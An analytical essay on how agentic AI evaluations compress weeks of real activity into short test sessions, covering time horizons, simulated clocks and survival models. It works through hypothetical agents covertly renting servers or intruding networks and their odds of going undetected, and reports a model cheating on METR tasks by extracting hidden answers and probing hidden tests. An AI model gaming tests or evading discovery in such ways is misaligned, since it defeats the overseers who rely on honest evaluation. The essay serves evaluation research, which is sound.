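# Compressing weeks of real activity into single sessions in agentic AI evaluations

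## Four ways of counting how long a task takes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form, then reading the result and choosing the next step. The model itself only produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, for tools, memory and wake-ups. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters here because much of what keeps an agent going over several days is part of the harness.

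AI companies and outside institutes test what agents can do, in some cases to find out whether an agent could do something dangerous, such as copying itself to new machines or breaking into a company's network. The tester gives the agent a task with defined criteria for success and an environment to work in, often an imitation of the real setting. The agent works until it finishes, gives up or uses up its token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one run (a token is a word or part of one). The session often ends within hours. Outside the test, the same activity could take weeks, mostly because of time spent waiting for other people and institutions. A test session that removes or skips those delays is a compressed run. What one can infer from it about the slow version depends first on what one means by "how long".

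### One server, four durations

Suppose an agent has to rent a server and pay for it with money it has earned online. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A skilled person would need 6 hours to compare offers, open accounts, fill in forms and set up the machine. The agent does the same work in 1 hour. But the cloud provider takes 2 days to check the customer's identity, then 3 days to approve a higher quota (the limit on how much an account may use). A payment company then holds the agent's first earnings for 7 days. If each step must wait for the previous one to finish, the agent gets its server after about 12 days.

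| Measure | What it counts | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | The working time a skilled person needs, without waiting | 6 hours |
| Agent runtime | The real time the agent spends computing and using tools | 1 hour |
| Calendar time | The real time from start to end, waits included | 12 days and 1 hour |
| Simulated time | The time on a test environment's own clock, which can jump ahead | 1 hour or 12 days, depending on how the tester sets up the clock |

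METR, a non-profit evaluator, uses human task time as the scale for the best-known measurements of agents, the time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the estimated human task time at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long an agent can work alone. METR publishes no exact agent runtimes because they vary with the company that hosts the model and with the agent's setup, but it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

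That speed makes little difference to the server's timeline. A person would need 12 days and 6 hours, even working through the night, and the agent needs 12 days and 1 hour. Working six times as fast therefore cuts the calendar time by less than 2%, and an infinitely fast agent would still need 12 days. Those 12 days are external waits, which are delays outside the worker's control that faster work does not shorten.

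Waits of this length are common. Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* gives about 3 business days for the manual review of a customer who wants services in mainland China. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a quota increase might take a couple of days and that a new account may start with quotas below the usual default. Stripe, a payment company, holds a new merchant's first payout for 7 to 14 days, or up to 30 in countries such as Brazil. According to its help page, the delay "cannot be waived under any circumstances".

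### Clocks that jump

Simulated time needs more care than the other measures, because no single rule ties it to the agent's runtime. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of models on problems that go on unfolding while the model thinks, uses three different rules. Under a wall clock the environment moves on by the real time the model takes, so slow hosting makes for late actions. Under a paused clock the environment freezes while the model generates text. Under a token clock the environment advances in proportion to the amount of text. If *B* tokens correspond to one interval between observations, and the environment produces *f* observations per simulated second, then a model that generates *n* tokens before it acts will act after a delay of

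$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}$$

simulated seconds. With 50 tokens per interval and 2 observations per second (values picked for illustration), 3,000 tokens of deliberation cost 30 simulated seconds, on fast hardware and slow hardware alike.

Tests that cover weeks use coarser rules. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee economy of six firms, every business command moves the agent's clock forward by 30 minutes within a ten-hour working day, while reading or writing notes takes no simulated time. Its main experiments last 90 simulated days, so at 20 commands a day, each agent can issue at most 1,800 business commands. At an assumed but plausible ten seconds per command, an agent would finish all 1,800 in five hours.

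*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), software from Apple for testing and training agents over many sessions, has the most elaborate clock. It runs in real time while the agent is busy and jumps to the next scheduled event once nothing is running. Programs that check the computer's clock get the simulated time, so an alarm the agent sets for Tuesday morning goes off on the simulated Tuesday. Jung and colleagues chose this mixture because simpler simulations, which jump from event to event, can move time forward while the agent is still using its tools.

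They report compressing a month into hours this way. A jumping clock saves more time when more of the activity is idle. It reduced the time at most 4.3-fold on one set of time-dependent scenarios, but would cut the server example from 289 hours to 1.

### What a compressed run removes

Waiting is the most visible loss, and a tester can remove it in two ways. The tester can delete the wait, so that the approval arrives as soon as the agent asks for it and it is still the first afternoon, or keep the wait on the simulated clock and jump ahead to day 12. The session takes an hour on the server either way, but the two methods can differ a good deal for the agent. After a jump, a login may have expired or a price may have changed, provided the tester has built such changes into the environment.

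An approval by someone else involves a decision as well as a delay. AWS support, for example, may approve a quota request, deny it or approve it in part. The simplest substitute in a test is a script that answers "approved" at once, which removes both the delay and the possibility of refusal. To make refusal possible again, a tester can have a second language model play the reviewer, much as a second model plays the customer in the tests of customer-service agents that Anthropic describes. This reviewer could turn the agent down or ask an awkward question, but it would still answer within seconds. Unless the tester adds them, it would also have no colleagues to consult and no file on the applicant from the previous week.

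Rate limits cap how many actions an account may take in a given period, such as messages per hour or sign-ups per day. An environment on a tester's own machines need not have rate limits, and without them the token budget is often the main restraint on the agent. An agent that reaches a daily rate limit can continue the next day, but the run ends when the token budget is used up. A tester can also keep a rate limit and express it in simulated time. *CoffeeBench* effectively does this by allowing 20 commands per simulated day.

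Persistence over days is harder to replace. In a one-hour session, the agent may be able to hold nearly everything it has read in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. Over 12 days, the harness is likely to stop and restart the agent several times, so on day 9 the agent remembers only what it or the harness wrote down earlier. Its accounts, passwords and unfinished work also have to survive the restarts. The usual test replaces all this with one unbroken session. Anthropic advises testers to start every trial from a clean environment. This is sound advice because leftovers from an earlier trial can inflate a score, but it also means the agent has nothing from earlier days unless the tester supplies it.

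Some testers do include the interruption. In the system that Jung and colleagues built, the software ends the agent's session at a set point, saves its files and memory, and restores them when the next simulated day begins, without an overnight wait. An agent that works through many such days also needs some sense of elapsed time. *Your agents are not time aware* describes an experiment in which two coding agents had to predict their own runtimes and estimate them afterwards. The post argues that very long tasks require an agent to know how long it has been working and how much time remains before a deadline. In an hour-long session with instant approvals, an agent can succeed without knowing either.

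### Long-running and long-lived agents

A task can be long without containing any external waits. One agent might debug a large program for 30 hours without a break, while the agent that rents the server spreads a single hour of work over 12 days. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *ReLiveGym* test environment replays recorded weeks of news, market data and social media, call the first kind of agent long-running and the second long-lived. Long-running agents work non-stop on a hard problem, for instance in programming or mathematics, and the environment typically changes only through what they do. Long-lived agents act intermittently over days to months, in a world that changes whether or not they are watching.

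For a long-lived agent, timing is part of the task. Jin and colleagues score both what the agent delivers and when, so an alert about a market counts only if it comes before the price moves. The agent therefore needs a way to wake up at the right time. It can set a sleep timer, write a small program that watches for some condition, or keep a calendar of scheduled jobs, and the choice affects how well it performs. *SentinelBench* (2026) also tests timing, using 100 monitoring scenarios on imitation websites in which progress depends on recognising when to wait and when to respond.

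Compression affects one of these two kinds of work far more than the other. The 30-hour debugging job has few or no external waits, so a tester can run it at full length and lose little. A compressed run of the server task drops 288 of its 289 hours. Good results on long unbroken work are evidence that an agent can keep working for many hours, but they don't show whether it can resume a task three days later in changed circumstances. Dangerous activities probably mix the two kinds of work. Someone breaking into a network might analyse software for hours without a pause and then wait days for an administrator to log in.

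### Why testers compress

The most obvious reason to compress the activity is speed. METR runs each of its tasks six times for every model, which makes about 1,000 runs. In theory these take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. If each run lasted 12 days, every restart would take another 12. Jung and colleagues call running multi-session scenarios in real time "prohibitively slow".

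Saving money is a more limited reason to compress a task. A compressed run avoids paying for machines and staff while nothing happens, but the model still has to read and write as much text as the work requires, and that text costs money. Jin and colleagues used a clock that skips all waiting, but still left out the stronger models of a family whose cheaper models already used up $20 in a single run. That is not much for one run, but they tested eight models and repeated each configuration three to six times.

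Testers also need to repeat a run under the same conditions, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Conditions at a real cloud provider would vary. Its staff might treat the tenth application from the same laboratory differently from the first, and its prices and rules would change between one model's test and the next. Replayed or scripted environments present every model with the same weeks of events.

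Safety is another reason to simulate these tasks. Anthropic lists having no effect on real users as an advantage of automated tests, and for dangerous capabilities this can outweigh every other consideration. To run the server example in the real world, a tester would have to give an agent real money and let it deal with real companies, perhaps under a false identity. A realistic intrusion would need a victim, or at least an organisation willing to be attacked for weeks.

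These are good reasons to compress, but none of them bears on whether an agent that succeeds in one hour would also succeed over 12 days. Over the longer period, the agent could lose coherence, meaning that it no longer keeps to the goal or to a correct picture of the situation. By day 9 it might have forgotten which account passed the identity check and apply a second time, or it might have drifted into another project. Somebody could also notice the activity. If an account sits for a week while a payment clears, a fraud team has that week to look at it, but a script that approves everything at once includes no such review.

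There is some evidence that pre-release tests miss things of this kind. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it paused access to the model. The tests' lack of calendar time may not be the explanation. OpenAI points to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that could also happen in one long unbroken session. To tell such explanations apart, one has to ask of each kind of evidence whether the agent stays coherent for as much calendar time as the activity needs, and whether it stays undetected for that long.

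## When skipping a wait changes the result

A test can skip a wait without distorting the result. Engineers routinely skip machines' idle time and have worked out when this is legitimate. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing machine bearing that has a median life of 12 years in a household that washes 8 loads a week. Running the machine 16 times a day, or 112 times a week, cuts this to roughly 10 months, because the test leaves out only the hours when the machine is idle.

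Inferring 12 years from 10 months is valid only if the bearing lasts for the same number of loads at either pace. Engineers call this reciprocity, and when it fails, a fast test can understate or overstate durability. A toaster with no time to cool between cycles builds up heat, which can make it seem less durable than it is. A fast test overstates the durability of products that deteriorate while idle, and of some copying machine parts that last for more copies when the machine prints at a higher rate. For such cases engineers often use a power rule, in which running a product *r* times as often as normal speeds up its ageing by a factor of *r*<sup>*p*</sup>. They estimate *p* by testing at two or more rates, and *p* is 1 when reciprocity holds. If *p* were 0.8 for the bearing (an invented value), the 10-month test would represent about 7 years of normal use instead of 12.

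A single exponent is unlikely to work for an agent, because a wait can change the agent's memory, its accounts and what people know about it, each in a different way.

### Four conditions for a harmless skip

A tester who skips a wait has to guess the state in which the agent and its surroundings would have come out of it. The skip is harmless if the agent's chance of success from the guessed state equals its chance from the real one. This is so if four conditions hold together:

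- Events during the wait do not depend on what the agent did beforehand.
- The agent resumes with the memory, credentials and running processes that it would really have.
- The delay itself costs nothing.
- No observer gathers evidence in the meantime.

Some waits can be skipped without changing the result. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour computation on an isolated test machine and has nothing else to do until it ends. The tester can jump to the end because nobody is watching and the result does not depend on the time of day. Jung and colleagues built a clock that jumps ahead under similar conditions.

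Events during the seven-day hold on the agent's first earnings in the server example can change the result, even though this wait also looks empty. A tester can imitate an expired login, or a bill that fell due while the money was on hold, by changing the environment before the agent resumes. The fraud team's review of the account during that week is harder to imitate, because the tester would have to know what the team would have found.

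Approvals are not independent of the agent's actions, because both the decision and the length of the wait depend on the application the agent wrote. Skipping to the day of the decision can still be accurate, but only if the tester's stand-in for the reviewer takes that application into account. Reviewers may also keep a refused application on file and count it against the agent's next one.

When a task involves a rate limit, the test result can depend on whether the tester skips the waiting or removes the limit. Suppose a plan needs 300 sign-ups and the website allows 10 a day. If the tester keeps the limit and moves the clock forward a day after every tenth sign-up, the plan still takes 30 simulated days, and the agent may look for a better one. If the tester removes the limit, 300 sign-ups take a few minutes and brute force becomes the obvious choice. The agent may then pass with a method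 that would be too slow or too conspicuous outside the test.

The effect of persistence depends mainly on what the agent resumes with. In the 30-workday tests by Jung and colleagues, every set-up with a memory scored higher than the same harness with its memory switched off, for all ten models, so the tester's choice of what to restore can change the result considerably. An unbroken session may raise the agent's score by keeping an account number it needs in context. It may also lower the score by burying that number under hours of irrelevant text that a short file of notes would have left out. Skipping the wait more clearly helps the agent with credentials and running processes. Over 12 days, passwords expire, machines restart and background programs crash, but an hour-long session gives few of these faults time to occur.

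### A simple survival model

When the main thing missing from a test is the risk of discovery, simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how much this matters. Let *w* be the agent's success rate at the work itself, which a compressed run estimates. Let *d* be the chance, on any given day, that somebody discovers the activity and stops it. If *d* is the same every day, the chance of surviving *T* days is (1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup>, and

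$$P(\text{success over } T \text{ days}) = w\,(1-d)^{T}.$$

If the agent that rents a server has a 3% chance of being discovered each day (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), its chance of going undiscovered for the 12 days is 0.97<sup>12</sup>, or about 69%. A test score of 50% would then correspond to a real success rate of about 35%. Over 60 days, the chance of going undiscovered is about 16%, and the same test score would correspond to a real success rate of about 8%.

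Refusals lower the figure further. If the provider accepts 90% of these identity checks and 80% of these quota requests (also invented rates), the agent gets past both 72% of the time. Multiplying the previous figure by 72% gives 25% over the 12 days, half the test result.

The length *T* is not always obvious. An agent stealing one file needs to stay hidden only until it has the file, because discovery a week later would not stop the theft. An agent that keeps itself running on a rented server has no fixed end date. With a 3% chance of discovery each day, it would last 33 days on average, however well it did the original work.

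The formula also treats success at the work and survival as independent, which they probably aren't. A careful agent may be better at both, or an agent may succeed by sending out dozens of applications and get caught for the same reason. With a 50% success rate at the work and a 69% chance of survival, the chance of both could be anywhere from 19%, if all the discovered runs would otherwise have succeeded, to 50%, if they would all have failed anyway. A compressed run without observers cannot narrow this range.

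### Why one daily rate can mislead

A bigger weakness is that *d* is constant, because discovery may depend on what the agent does and hardly at all on how many days pass. Suppose that only three acts in the server example can attract attention (the identity check, the quota request and the first payment), each with an 11.5% chance of discovery. Survival over the 12 days is again about 69%. If longer waits between these acts stretched the 12 days to 60, survival would still be 69%, whereas the daily rate gives 16%. If discovery works like this, a tester can delete the waits without changing the result, provided that somebody in the test examines the three acts as critically as the real companies would.

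Evidence can also accumulate, so that the daily risk of detection rises the longer the activity goes on. For example, a fraud analyst learns little from one odd login but can see a pattern in ten.

Networks also differ in how closely they are watched. Suppose half of them have a 5.5% chance of detecting an intruder each day and the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average is still 3%, but 39% of intruders survive 60 days instead of 16%, because nearly three quarters of those in the poorly watched networks remain undetected. These make up about 96% of all survivors, so the survivors' average daily risk falls to 0.7%. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that intruders get better at hiding over time, although the risk in each network never changed. Whenever detection rates differ between networks, using the average daily rate underestimates long-term survival.

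Real intrusions by people vary at least this much. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins and reports their dwell time, which is how long the intruder was in the network before being discovered. The second column below shows figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations during 2025. The other columns show what those figures would imply if the chance of discovery were the same every day.

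| Cases | Reported dwell time | Implied daily rate | Survival over 12 days | Survival over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investigations | Median 14 days | 4.8% | 55% | 5% |
| Espionage, and North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days | 0.6% | 93% | 71% |
| Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Average 393 days | 0.25% | 97% | 86% |

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that intruders install on devices where the usual security software does not run. Its users picked places that few people monitor and avoided conspicuous behaviour. These choices, rather than the length of the activity, explain why they would go undetected for 60 days so much more often than intruders in general.

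These rates cannot be applied directly to an agent. Mandiant investigates only intrusions that came to light, so the most successful ones are missing and the true rates may be lower. Dwell time also depends on more than the defenders' skill. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victims learned of the break-in from the attackers, who have to make contact to demand money. An agent that was not seeking a ransom would not have that reason to reveal itself. Mandiant also points out that the standard 90 days of log storage is too short to reconstruct how an intruder got in a year earlier.

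### Ord's half-life and its clock

The success rate at the work, *w*, may itself follow a survival curve. At the University of Oxford, Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail much as radioactive atoms decay. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, a property that statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is then

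$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where *T*<sub>50</sub> is the agent's 50% time horizon and acts as its half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds with some other probability *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. For an 80% success rate this comes to 0.32, or about 19 minutes.

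Ord suggests that if a task is a chain of many small steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole task, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. If results fit this curve well, that would be a sign that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

Ord's evidence was METR's set of 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while the exponential curve predicts 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. By eye, the exponential curve fitted the results for several agents about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord had made no formal statistical comparison and called the results "merely suggestive".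 Human results did not fit the exponential curve. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Ord states that the half-life in this model is measured in human task time, not clock time, which is the model's most important feature for compressed tests. The server job contains 6 hours of human work whether the identity check takes 2 days or 20, so the model predicts the same success rate either way. METR's data could hardly show an effect of waiting. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work notes that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration.

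Work and waiting therefore need separate terms. If *H* is the human task time and *H*<sub>50</sub> the agent's horizon, both in hours, the two models combine into

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-H/H_{50}}\,(1-d)^{T}.$$

An agent with a 6-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing the server work and, with the assumed 3% daily risk, a 35% chance of succeeding overall. Treating the horizon as a half-life in calendar time gives an absurd result. Twelve days contain 48 periods of 6 hours, so the agent would succeed less than once in 200 trillion attempts. It is equally wrong to conclude that an agent with a 300-hour horizon could stay active and undetected for 300 hours, because the horizon doesn't measure *d*.

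Later work has challenged the constant hazard even for the work itself. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis after another researcher had refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}.$$

In the Weibull curve, *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard falls as a task goes on (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* equal to 1) or rises (*k* above 1). The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, an agent would complete 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model. On tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, it would complete 74%, compared with 84% under the half-life model. Ord adds that the data are not enough to determine which curve to use. The Weibull curve and METR's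 curve fit about equally well, but the task length for 99% reliability is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve.

The hazard may only appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this appearance can arise in the same way as the apparent safety of old intrusions. If every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder per minute than others, the long tasks that agents completed would mostly be the easier ones, and the pooled curve would flatten. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that the usual horizon curves are also compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, so one run per task cannot show that the hazard falls.

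Repeated runs of the same task can provide more information. On one of Zhao's example curves, at the task length where half of single runs succeed, two runs of the same task would both succeed in 33% of cases if the hazard falls (*k* = 0.8), 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises (*k* = 2). With a rising hazard, an agent completes a given task either nearly always or nearly never, so its runs tend to have the same outcome.

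Zhao found no model in METR's public data whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models. The newer release gave the same result for only three of five models. That result disappeared for all of the ten strongest models in the newer release when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also assumes that a 10-minute task behaves like the first 10 minutes of a longer one. If it doesn't, the same figures might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

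It is an open question whether agents become more or less likely to fail as their work goes on. Either answer would concern hours of human work, so it would not show whether an agent that has waited for a week is less likely to fail on the eighth day.

### Errors in both directions

So far compression has mostly made agents look better than they are, by hiding refusals, discovery and lost memory. But a compressed run also removes opportunities that time would give an agent. An agent that fails on the first afternoon could try again the next week. It could look up what went wrong, ask the provider's support staff, find a human accomplice or hand part of the job to another agent. For as long as it could pay, it could also use more computation than a test's token budget allows, for instance to prepare an alternative during some of the 288 hours of waiting.

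Retries can change the result a lot. Suppose the server agent starts again after each unnoticed failure, and each attempt takes 12 days and is independent of the others. Its chance of success is 35% after one attempt and 47% after two, and it approaches 53% with unlimited attempts. That is slightly above the 50% from the test, despite the daily risk of discovery.

This calculation is generous because attempts are rarely independent. Zhao cites two other researchers who found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that cannot get past an identity check on Monday will probably fail it again on Friday unless it has learned something or found help in between.

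The agent might also apply to two providers at once, so the waits overlap. If discovery at one doesn't affect the other, the chance that at least one application succeeds within 12 days rises from 35% to 57%. If discovery at either exposes both, the chance rises only to 36%, because twice as many people are watching.

Working faster also reduces exposure to detection. If an intrusion takes 480 hours of human work, a person working eight hours a day, every day, needs 60 days and has a 16% chance of staying undetected at the assumed daily risk. An agent that works six times as fast, around the clock, needs 3.3 days and has a 90% chance. Human dwell times can therefore overstate how long an agent would have to stay hidden. If the intrusion also includes 12 days of external waits, the agent needs 15.3 days and its chance drops to 63%, compared with 11% for the person. The agent's advantage shrinks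 further if discovery depends on conspicuous acts, because performing all of them in three days gives defenders just as many chances to notice.

Evaluators cannot always tell in advance which waits are external. In some break-ins, one criminal group gains access and another exploits it. Mandiant reports that the median time between these two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, apparently because the groups now arrange the hand-over beforehand instead of selling access afterwards. Someone who timed these attacks in 2022 might have mistaken the delay for a fixed part of the activity.

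Which error is larger depends on the activity. When failures do little harm to the attempt and nobody connects them, as with applications to many small providers under different names, a compressed run may well underestimate the agent, so a low score is weak evidence that the agent would fail in practice. A compressed run is likely to overestimate the agent when the real activity requires weeks inside one well-monitored network, where a single mistake ends the attempt and the defenders keep records. An hour-long test without defenders leaves out most of that difficulty, even if the agent scores well.

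## Time horizons measured against human working hours

A time horizon measures human working hours, not how long an agent can act alone, because METR derives it from the time people spend working on tasks.

### From human working time to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are short tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between 1 minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. A typical one-hour task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a program that uses them to convert data files from one format to another. Every task is self-contained, and software scores the result.

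METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the same tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, they received bonuses for speed or success and had an eight-hour time limit. The original study used over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

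METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For example, if three people succeeded in 2, 4 and 8 hours, METR would multiply the times and take the cube root, which gives 4 hours. The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours. A fourth person who gave up would not affect the result. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

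Next, the agent attempts each task, currently in six independent runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark that represents human performance. They then fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human task time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

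Here *t* is the human task time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ*(*x*) is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), and the second form follows if the logarithms are natural. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Fitting finds the *h* and *β* that best match all the runs.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1. If *β* is 1, an agent would complete a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and a fifth of tasks four times as long.

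These percentages describe a collection of tasks, and the chance of success on any particular task can be very different. METR found this with GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore a weaker guide to the risk of one specific dangerous activity than it appears, because the agent might nearly always complete that activity.

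### Where calendar time drops out

Using self-contained tasks removes most of the calendar time before anyone measures how long the work takes. These tasks don't involve a landlord, bank or support desk, so nobody has to wait for a reply. A program may take a while to run, but nobody waits days for an approval.

The way METR times people removes more of the delays. People who are asked to finish quickly have no reason to put the work aside and come back to it next week, so the result estimates how long a skilled person takes when working without delay. The server job from the earlier example would count as 6 hours.

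The formula doesn't account for waiting either. Its only measure of task length is *t*, which is based on human working time. The agent's runtime isn't included, so an agent that solves a task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that needs three hours, provided both stay within the limits on tokens and time. Thomas Kwa, first author on the original paper, explains on METR's website that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

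Much of the work in a real activity that takes weeks is not serial. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. A task is long in METR's sense only if its parts depend on each other, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by someone who knows the earlier repairs.

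By this definition, keeping a rented server running for 60 days might not be a long task. Suppose the upkeep is one three-minute chore a day, such as renewing a login or paying a bill, and missing one ends the activity. With a 16-hour horizon and *β* at 1, the curve gives each chore a 99.7% chance of success, and the agent would complete all 60 about 83% of the time. If the true figure per chore were 99%, the agent would complete all 60 only 55% of the time.

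METR's data are not sufficient to distinguish these two cases. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Marcus objects more broadly, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a graph based on only 50% success gives no information about reliable performance. For an activity made up of small chores over many weeks, reliability on short tasks could matter more than the horizon.

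### A month of 167 hours

Kwa and colleagues at METR define one month as about 167 working hours, rather than the 720 hours in a 30-day calendar month, because people cannot work around the clock. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as a new employee does.

An agent can do a month of human work in less than a month. At six times human speed, the ratio in the server example, 167 hours of work would take 28 hours of agent runtime, so a test of a month-long task could start on Monday morning and end on Tuesday afternoon. Passing it would show that the agent can do a very large piece of connected work, but would require the agent to stay coherent for only a little over a day.

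How close are current models to such a task? The following is arithmetic beyond the range of the data. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. A fourfold ratio between the two makes *β* equal to 1, so the chance of success on a 167-hour task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+167/16} \approx 0.09,$$

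or 9%. The inputs matter a lot. With an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours instead of 4, the answer would be 12%. It may seem odd that a worse result on short tasks improves the forecast for long ones. The reason is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a wider gap between the 80% and 50% horizons makes the whole curve flatter. Kwa warns about this connection between the two ends of the curve.

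The 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is also a lower bound. If that horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 4, the chance of completing a month-long project would be 25%. Ord's constant-hazard model, which he later withdrew, gives less than 0.1% with the original 16 hours. Estimates that range from under 0.1% to 25% are of little use for judging whether a particular month-long project would succeed, and all of them leave out external waits and the risk of discovery.

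The question will probably become more pressing soon. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a pace of one doubling every four months, which would make that increase take about 14 months. At the seven months per doubling that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, it would take two years. Kwa nevertheless calls speculation about the effects of month-long or year-long horizons "fraught". The set of tasks from which METR draws its suite isn't very well defined, so reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

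### Current values and the end of the scale

Published time-horizon estimates became much less certain as they grew. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR had too few failures to determine the limit of its abilities. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

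A colleague of Kwa's pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If people had to stop after eight hours, ratings well above that must be based mainly on estimates. A consistent error in those estimates would shift the horizons of the models that people now care about.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failure after several hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how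 fast models are improving than of what a given model can do in a given number of hours.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere it rose much as METR assumes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

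Cheating also makes time horizons uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons and then uses a tool. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests were.

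How the tester scores cheating can substantially change an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in two of six runs, cheats in two and fails in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 67% if cheating counts as success. The curve then gives a different time horizon for each rate.

None of these scores measures what would have happened after the first exploit, which is what matters for a covert activity. METR's reviewers look for cheating after the runs are over, so their finding it cannot end a run early. On a monitored system, the first exploit might have ended the attempt, or nobody might have noticed it.

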